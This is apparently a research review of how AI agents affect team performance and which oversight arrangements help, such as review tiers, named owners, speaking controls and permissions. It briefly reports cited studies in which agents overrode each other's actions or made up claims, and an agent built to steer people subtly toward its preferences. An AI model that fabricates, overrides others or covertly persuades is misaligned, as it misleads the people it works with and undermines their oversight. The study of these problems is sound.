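Ju and Aral argue that businesslike communication makes teams with an agent more productive, but their figures give little support for this. In human pairs, a higher share of messages about the task was associated with fewer ads (−4.2). The 4.7 they report for teams with an agent is the difference from that figure. Adding the two shows that a team with an agent that discussed only the task would be expected to make only about 0.5 more ads than one that never discussed it.

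These results come from the paper's February 2026 version. The March 2025 version gives the gain per person as 60% in one place and 70% in another, and reports that teams with an agent made as many ads as human pairs. The later version excludes 83 sessions in which one of two human partners dropped out. Those sessions produced only about 114 ads, so excluding them raised the average for human pairs and made the agent look less effective by comparison.

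### A better player and a worse team

Ju and Aral's teams had never worked together before, but in *Super Mario Meets AI*, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) replaced a person with an AI in teams that had already practised. The task was a Nintendo game in which players run around a kitchen collecting ingredients. The AI was the game's own computer player, which doesn't use a language model and can't discuss its plans.

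In Harvard Business Review's *When AI Teammates Come On Board* (2024), Bruce Kogut describes an experiment in which 110 two-person teams played 12 one-minute rounds of a game. Two teams shared a screen and had to avoid running into each other. After six rounds, a computer player replaced one member of some teams.

Playing alone, the computer collected 7.5 ingredients per round and people collected 6.4. Only 3% of people did better than the computer. Yet in the first round after the computer replaced one member of a team, those teams collected 8% fewer ingredients than teams that had kept both members. The gap halved over the next four rounds and was gone by the last round.

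The main problem was coordination. According to Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance*, people became worse at anticipating each other's movements and bumped into each other more often. They also put in less effort and trusted their team less. Although the whole team earned a bonus for good results, 84% of people preferred a human teammate. In the mountain-rescue experiment, students whose team included an AI also felt they belonged less.

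When one team received the computer player, the all-human team on the same screen also collected fewer ingredients, and its losses were about as large. A company that tests an agent in one team and measures only that team could therefore miss about half of the total loss.

Any change of partner can disrupt a team, so a comparison with teams that kept both members can't show how much of the drop was due to the AI. According to an earlier abstract of *Super Mario Meets AI*, the researchers also randomly gave some teams a new human player. Kogut told Harvard Business Review that only the AI disrupted neighbouring teams, but he didn't say how much a team's own score fell when its new member was human.

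Teams of skilled players, however, collected slightly more ingredients with the computer player than before. The researchers suggest that these teams had routines that made it easier to adapt to a new kind of partner.

### Coordination loss

A team's result depends on how well its members' work fits together as well as on how good each of them is. The psychologist Ivan Steiner described this in 1972 by subtracting what a group loses in working together from what its members could achieve. For two members,

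team result = first member's output + second member's output − coordination loss

Suppose Maya and Tom can each repair 10 faults a day when they work alone. Together they lose two repairs a day because they sometimes change the same piece of code:

10 + 10 − 2 = 18

An agent that can repair 14 faults a day replaces Tom. Maya now spends part of the day finding out what it has changed, and some of its repairs undo hers. Together these problems cost seven repairs:

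10 + 14 − 7 = 17

The agent is 40% better than Tom and makes four more repairs, but the team loses five more repairs to coordination, so it repairs one fault fewer overall. Replacing Tom would help only if the agent's advantage were larger than the extra coordination loss.

The same sum can be done roughly for the kitchen game. If solo scores simply added up, two average people would collect 12.8 ingredients per round, and a person with the computer player would collect 13.9, about 9% more. In the last round, the teams with the computer player only matched the all-human teams. They had apparently recovered from the disruption but still weren't benefiting from the better player. Solo scores don't add up exactly because players get in each other's way, but that is also a coordination loss.

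Adding an agent can cause a loss in the same way as replacing a person with one. If Tom stays and the agent joins, the team gains the agent's 14 repairs, but both people have to keep track of its changes and whether the other person has already checked them.

### When the AI is a person

An AI might also lower a team's result just because people think it is an AI. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* tested how people react to a supposed AI teammate. Teams of three steered a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. Each member controlled one part of its movement and saw only part of the view. Ten teams had three ordinary participants. In the other 12, the third member was "Alice", an experimenter who knew the task well but was presented as an advanced AI.

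Although their third member was an expert, teams with the AI agent Alice passed through fewer rings than all-human teams. There was no reliable difference on easy courses, but the all-human teams did better on harder ones. People who flew with Alice also moved their controls more often, while Alice moved its controls about as often as a human in the same role. The researchers think people were trying to make up for faults they saw in the AI. Over three sessions, people came to trust Alice more and find it more helpful, but their teams still did worse than the all-human teams.

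The researchers also suggest that the teams with Alice did worse because they talked less. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was just as clear in the runs where nobody was allowed to talk.

The experiment also doesn't show that the word "AI" caused the difference. The third member of an all-human team was a beginner who learned the task along with the others, whereas the experimenter had trained to play Alice the same way every time. A partner that doesn't adapt may be hard to fly with, whatever people call it. The researchers also tested the all-human teams in one phase and the teams with Alice in another, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. In Cooke's drone experiments, crews did equally well whether or not they thought their human pilot was synthetic.

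An experiment with another game gives some support to the idea that adapting matters. University of Newcastle's *The best team player* (2023) describes a game like Pong in which the AI player was exactly as skilled as the human players. Pairs of people still beat human-AI pairs, and the people were better at reading and adjusting to their partner.

### What stronger models could change

The result about images is the easiest for newer models to overturn. Ju and Aral's agent used GPT-4o to judge images and DALL-E 3 to generate them, and the researchers expect AI to get better at choosing images. A more capable agent could also produce many more ads in 40 minutes, especially if it could submit them, so the drop in output per team may not last.

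GPT-4 did not give pairs at Procter & Gamble a clear benefit, but a stronger model might. It might equally help people working alone even more, leaving a second person with less to contribute. The similarity of the ads could be harder to reduce, because a better model may still give everyone similar suggestions.

More skill alone would probably not have helped the kitchen teams, because their computer player already outperformed almost everyone. An agent that could explain where it was going might have helped. The experiment with Alice used no model, so better models can't change its result. But people who work with agents every day may react differently from people who have just started using one.

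Poor coordination still makes groups of agents based on language models perform much worse. *CooperBench* (2026) found that coding agents working together did much worse than a single agent given the same total work. In *Worse Together*, Lampinen (2026) gave each agent a different user to serve and had the agents share a resource such as a calendar or a budget. In every setting, the group got worse results than a single agent serving all the users, even when the agents could message each other. Some agents stalled, overrode each other's actions or made up claims.

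*Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) found that adding members to a team could make its results worse if nothing organised their work. The finding comes from 1,482 sessions with simulated teams of people and AI. Simulated people may behave differently from real ones, but the experiments suggest that making each agent more capable won't by itself eliminate losses from poor coordination.

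As models improve, it becomes more important to compare teams with the AI working alone as well. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, although they did well at creating content. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) analyses medical data in which clinicians with a model's help did better than those without it, but no better than the model alone.

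Neither the Procter & Gamble experiment nor Ju and Aral's had an AI complete the whole task alone. An AI might have written equally good proposals without the employees, and a person might have made as many ads without the agent. *Pairit* (2026) describes a platform for running live experiments with any mix of people and agents. Researchers could use it to give the same task to one person, a pair and an AI alone, and then to the same people with an agent.

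## Which working arrangements help a team that includes an agent?

Researchers have tested few of the working arrangements they recommend for teams with an agent. The best-studied is giving people control over when the agent speaks, and people tend to prefer this to letting the agent decide. Naming one person to answer for the agent's work has indirect support from experiments on checking. The case for rules on reviewing an agent's work, giving it more freedom and undoing its actions rests mainly on interviews and argument.

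### Four forms of oversight

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee agents. They found four forms of oversight:

- Control set in advance: before giving the agent a task, the developer limits what it may do. One kept a list of things it must never delete.
- Joint planning: the developer and the agent work out a plan, and the developer splits the job into pieces small enough to test separately.
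- Live monitoring: the developer watches the agent work and stops it if it goes wrong.
- Review afterwards: the developer reads, tests and corrects the result.

The developers talked most about review and rarely monitored agents live. The researchers think live monitoring was rare because the tasks were small and the agents finished quickly. Correcting an agent midway also tended to fail, so one developer would stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Live monitoring probably matters more for agents that work for hours.

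Developers' reviews were often less thorough than they first sounded. Many developers treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, or judged the work by the agent's plan. One had reviewed every line of a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said the lines "looked legit". Reviewers also had to start again whenever the agent fixed something, because it might have changed other parts of the code.

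Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the researchers' own company. The answers fall into these four forms partly because the researchers asked what people did before, during and after a task.

The study is about individuals, but a team could divide the work. One person would manage the agent's permissions and standing instructions, since these affect everyone. Whoever wants a piece of work would plan it with the agent and monitor progress. A third person would review the result, because the planner may share the agent's mistaken assumptions. The reviewer would need to see the plan, and everyone would need to know who does what. Lindley and colleagues likewise say that teams need shared expectations about what to delegate, what to review, how to verify it and who does so.

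### One person who answers for the work

If several people could check an agent's work, each may leave it to the others. Bara's Human–AI Integration Framework (*HAIF*, 2026) therefore begins with the rule that every AI output has a named human owner. The team chooses the owner before the agent starts. The owner doesn't have to read everything personally, but accepts responsibility for the output.

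The evidence for this rule is indirect. People who shared the monitoring of an automated system did better when they expected feedback on their own performance. A safety lead helped teams of agents on one of two jobs. Neither result involved a named owner in an office. The rule may matter most at companies that list agents on their org charts, where managers seemed to feel less responsible for an "AI employee's" work.

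An owner with too many tasks will hold up everyone else or approve work without reading it. The person named as owner can also get the blame for an agent they couldn't control, so they need time to check the work and the power to stop it.

### Rules for review and escalation

Without a rule, people may review a customer contract as quickly as an internal summary. Under HAIF, a team considers how well defined each task is, how easily someone can verify the result, how much harm an error would do, and how well the AI has done similar work. Based on these factors, the team assigns the task to one of four tiers or rules out using AI for it.

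| Tier | What the AI does | How people check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assisted | Helps a person who does the work | The person checks along the way |
| 2. Supervised | Produces the work | Someone reviews all of it before delivery |
| 3. Monitored | Produces the work | Someone checks a sample afterwards, initially 20%, alongside automatic checks |
| 4. Bounded | Works independently within set limits | People deal with exceptions and audit the work from time to time |

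For example, an agent with an established record on a well-defined, easily verified task would be in tier 3 if errors did little harm, and in tier 2 otherwise.

Checking a sample takes much less work than a full review but misses many individual errors. If an agent sorts 50 messages and gets two wrong, a random sample of 10 will include at least one of the errors only 36% of the time. Sampling is therefore better for estimating an agent's error rate over several weeks than for protecting any particular customer.

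HAIF also has reviewers escalate work they can't judge to someone who can, or learn to judge it themselves. If nobody can verify the work, the team shouldn't delegate it at that tier. A team could also require reviewers to state what they have checked and which part they can't judge, so that they don't escalate a document just to avoid reading it.

Bara had not tried HAIF with a real team when he published it in February 2026. He illustrates it with an invented team of six, in which a reviewer catches code that passes its tests but breaks a business rule. HAIF's rules are hard to apply even in this example. The team puts an update to the user documents in tier 2, although Bara's table appears to put it in tier 1, and the draft then needs heavy revision.

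He also acknowledges that HAIF fits work that a person hands over and gets back, but not a strategy that someone develops with an AI over 40 turns of conversation. For such work, he suggests that people stop every 25 to 30 minutes to explain, without the AI's help, what they have decided and why.

### Limits on when the agent speaks

In *Controlling AI Agent Participation in Group Conversations*, Houde, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025) tested Koala, an agent that ran on Llama 2, with six groups of three IBM employees who already knew each other. Each group brainstormed on Slack in three-minute sessions, first without Koala, then with a version that spoke only when addressed, and finally with one that also spoke unasked.

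Thirteen of the 18 people preferred the version of Koala that waited, and nobody preferred having no agent. Koala produced 73% of the ideas in the sessions it joined, but only a third of those that groups chose as their best. One person compared the proactive version to a "pedantic student" who left no room for others. Every group met the versions in the same order, so tiredness may have added to the complaints.

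The researchers then gave groups a control panel any member could use at any time. It let them turn off unprompted messages, raise the score an idea needed before Koala would post it, move replies into separate threads and shorten long messages. Fourteen of the 18 returned to try it and found the controls very useful. But the researchers had also switched to Llama 3 and rewritten Koala's instructions, so they can't attribute the better experience to the controls alone.

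Letting the agent decide when to speak is risky because models tend to speak too early. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, collected 35 group chats from 89 people. After each chat, the participants wrote messages that could have helped and marked when they would have welcomed each one. The researchers then had 15 models choose when to post these messages.

| | Within someone's acceptable period | Too early for everyone |
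|---|---|---|
| Models following the chat live | 50.5% | 46.4% |
| People following the chat live | 53.7% | 39.7% |
| Models that saw the whole chat first | 92.7% | not given |

The people in this comparison, who had not taken part in the chats, did only slightly better than the models' average. The best model chose someone's ideal moment more often than they did (33% against 24%). Good timing is therefore difficult for anyone who doesn't know what the group will say next. But the models also made the avoidable mistake of almost never considering whether to wait, and 93% of their explanations for speaking gave only the message's relevance as a reason.

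*ProACT* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which an agent stays silent while a group is making progress or solving its own problem. An agent can also ask before it intervenes. In *Observe, Ask, Intervene*, Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that people preferred a meeting agent that asked first to one that intervened without asking, although they explained away its criticism.

An agent that limits how often it speaks can still help a team. In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, an agent joined groups of four or five people and decided when to speak by weighing how urgently they needed information against how long it had been since it last spoke. It sent 18% of the messages, and people wrote as much as they did without it. Groups with the agent correctly picked the winner of a baseball game 76% of the time, compared with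 60% without it, but they were no better at predicting the number of runs. The researchers didn't test the agent without its limits, so the gain may have come from the information alone. Most of the researchers work for the company behind the chat platform used in the study.

Controlling an agent takes effort too. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (Johnson, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 18 pairs held video discussions with a voice agent called Lisa. In one version, Lisa stayed outside the conversation until someone invited it in. People often invited it early out of curiosity, then left it there even when it annoyed them. Pairs who did move it sometimes had to negotiate, as when one person asked, "Why'd you kick her out?" Teams could avoid some of this effort by agreeing on a default beforehand.

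### More freedom as the agent proves reliable

An agent given too much freedom at the start can make mistakes before anyone knows its weaknesses. Qadri and colleagues recommend that teams start with strict limits and loosen them as the agent shows it can do the work. One user of Google's Team Agent suggested starting with explicit instructions and letting the agent act unasked only after it had handled those well.

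HAIF requires a task to spend at least three work cycles in tier 1 before it can move to tier 2, another five before tier 3 and another eight before tier 4. With two-week cycles, reaching tier 4 takes at least 32 weeks. A task moves down immediately after a critical error, and any team member can order this without approval. Moving down is deliberately easier than moving up, because teams under pressure tend to delegate more and more.

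The numbers are Bara's estimates, and no experiment has compared gradual freedom with full freedom from the start. The schedule applies to each kind of task separately, which suits agents whose abilities are as uneven as Team Agent's. Its main weakness is that the underlying model may change several times in 32 weeks, and the team must then decide whether the agent's earlier record still applies.

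### Permissions, visible marks and reversal

In response to real incidents, Qadri and colleagues recommend separate permissions to limit what an agent can do, visible marks to show the team what it has done, and an undo function to limit the damage. In one incident, Team Agent treated differences between successive versions of a document as errors and left comments throughout it. The next morning, developers interrupted their work to deal with the notifications, and deleting the comments could not recover the time they had lost.

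Being able to undo an agent's actions can't replace limits on what it may do. A team might let it draft emails but not send them, or change a copy of the code but not the live version. Some developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study set such limits with deny lists and isolated test environments. The researchers didn't measure how many errors these prevented. Tighter permissions also make the agent less useful, and someone has to keep them up to date.

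### Spaces without agents

People may want to discuss hiring, disagree candidly or develop their own ideas without an agent present. Johnson and colleagues offer some evidence for keeping it out at first. Pairs often came up with ideas themselves when the agent, Lisa, waited to be invited, and Lisa then built on those ideas. When Lisa was present from the start, it supplied more of the new ideas and the people built on them.

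In a third version, only people took part in the shared conversation, and each person consulted Lisa in a private room. This made some discussions more adversarial. One person asked Lisa for an argument that would "destroy" their partner's reasoning, and people often reported only the answers that supported their own side. They also failed to notice when Lisa, which the researchers had designed to be subtly persuasive, steered them towards its preferences. A team may do better to keep a human-only space for discussion but consult the agent where everyone can see its answers. Someone would then have to tell the agent about relevant decisions.

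### Practising with the agent

Joint training is meant to teach people what an agent does well, how it fails and how to work around it. Practice alone doesn't reliably achieve this. Practice helped the kitchen-game teams catch up with all-human teams, but it didn't help the spacecraft teams do so. Neither experiment compared teams that had trained with their agent to teams that hadn't.

Training could instead target a specific weakness, although Skitka's warning about automation bias only partly worked. Bara suggests planting known errors and counting how many of them reviewers find. He also wants people to do some work without AI, because they can't check work that requires a skill they have lost. In his story, one developer hasn't written a test from scratch in three months. Such exercises take time, and the team may need to repeat them after the agent changes.

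### A week with one agent

Suppose Ben, a programmer, and Ruth, who runs customer support, join Maya, Tom and Ana on the shopping app. On Monday the five agree on who does what with the agent's work.

| Work | Assigns, watches and answers for it | Reviews | If the reviewer is away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair to the refund code | Tom | Ben reads all of it | Maya, a former programmer |
| Email to 20,000 customers | Ana | Ruth reads all of it | Maya |
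| Sorting 100 support messages by topic | Ruth | Ana checks 20 | The check waits |

Maya sets the agent's permissions and decides between conflicting instructions. The agent can change a test copy of the code but not the live app, and it can't email customers. It may post when someone addresses it, when it can't continue, and once a day at 4 p.m. Tom and the agent divide the refund repair into three steps.

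On Tuesday Tom sees that the second step has taken twice as long as expected. He stops the agent, corrects the plan and starts it again.

The repair is ready at 11 a.m. on Wednesday, but Ben is ill. After two hours without a reply, the agent follows the team's rule and alerts only the named substitute, Maya. She reads the repair and approves everything except the part for expired cards, which she says she can't judge. The team never treats silence as approval, so the repair stays out of the live app and Ana's email about it waits too.

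Ben returns on Thursday and finds that the code refunds some expired cards twice. Tom has the agent correct it, and Ben reads the whole repair again in case the correction changed anything else. Maya then approves the release. Ruth approves the email and Ana sends it.

On Friday Ana finds one wrong label among the 20 messages she checks. The team keeps checking samples of that work and reviewing all of the refund code.

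### Do the rules use up the time the agent saves?

These arrangements can take more time than the agent saves. Suppose the agent saves the five people 15 hours of writing and sorting. The Monday and Friday meetings last 45 minutes in total, or 3.75 hours for five people, and the reviews take another five hours, so the team saves 6.25 hours overall. If the agent had saved only eight hours, the team would have lost 45 minutes and also waited a day for Ben.

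The best answer is to spend time on checks only where an error would cost more. A check is worth making if

chance of an error × chance of catching it × loss from the error > time the check takes

Suppose one draft in 20 contains an error and a 10-minute check catches 60% of errors. The check is worthwhile only if an undetected error does more harm than losing 10 / (0.05 × 0.6) minutes of work, or about five and a half hours. A wrong label on a support message does far less harm than that, so Ana needn't check every label. A wrong promise to 20,000 customers could easily do more. The team should do a job by hand if that takes less time than the agent's work and the necessary checks combined.

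Bara argues that such rules are worth the effort because they improve estimates and reduce errors after delivery. In his story, a programming task falls from 8 units of effort to 5, even with review included, but he invented those figures. He also admits that some teams will ignore the rules under pressure. A team can test his argument by recording its errors and hours for a few weeks, including time spent on checks that find nothing.
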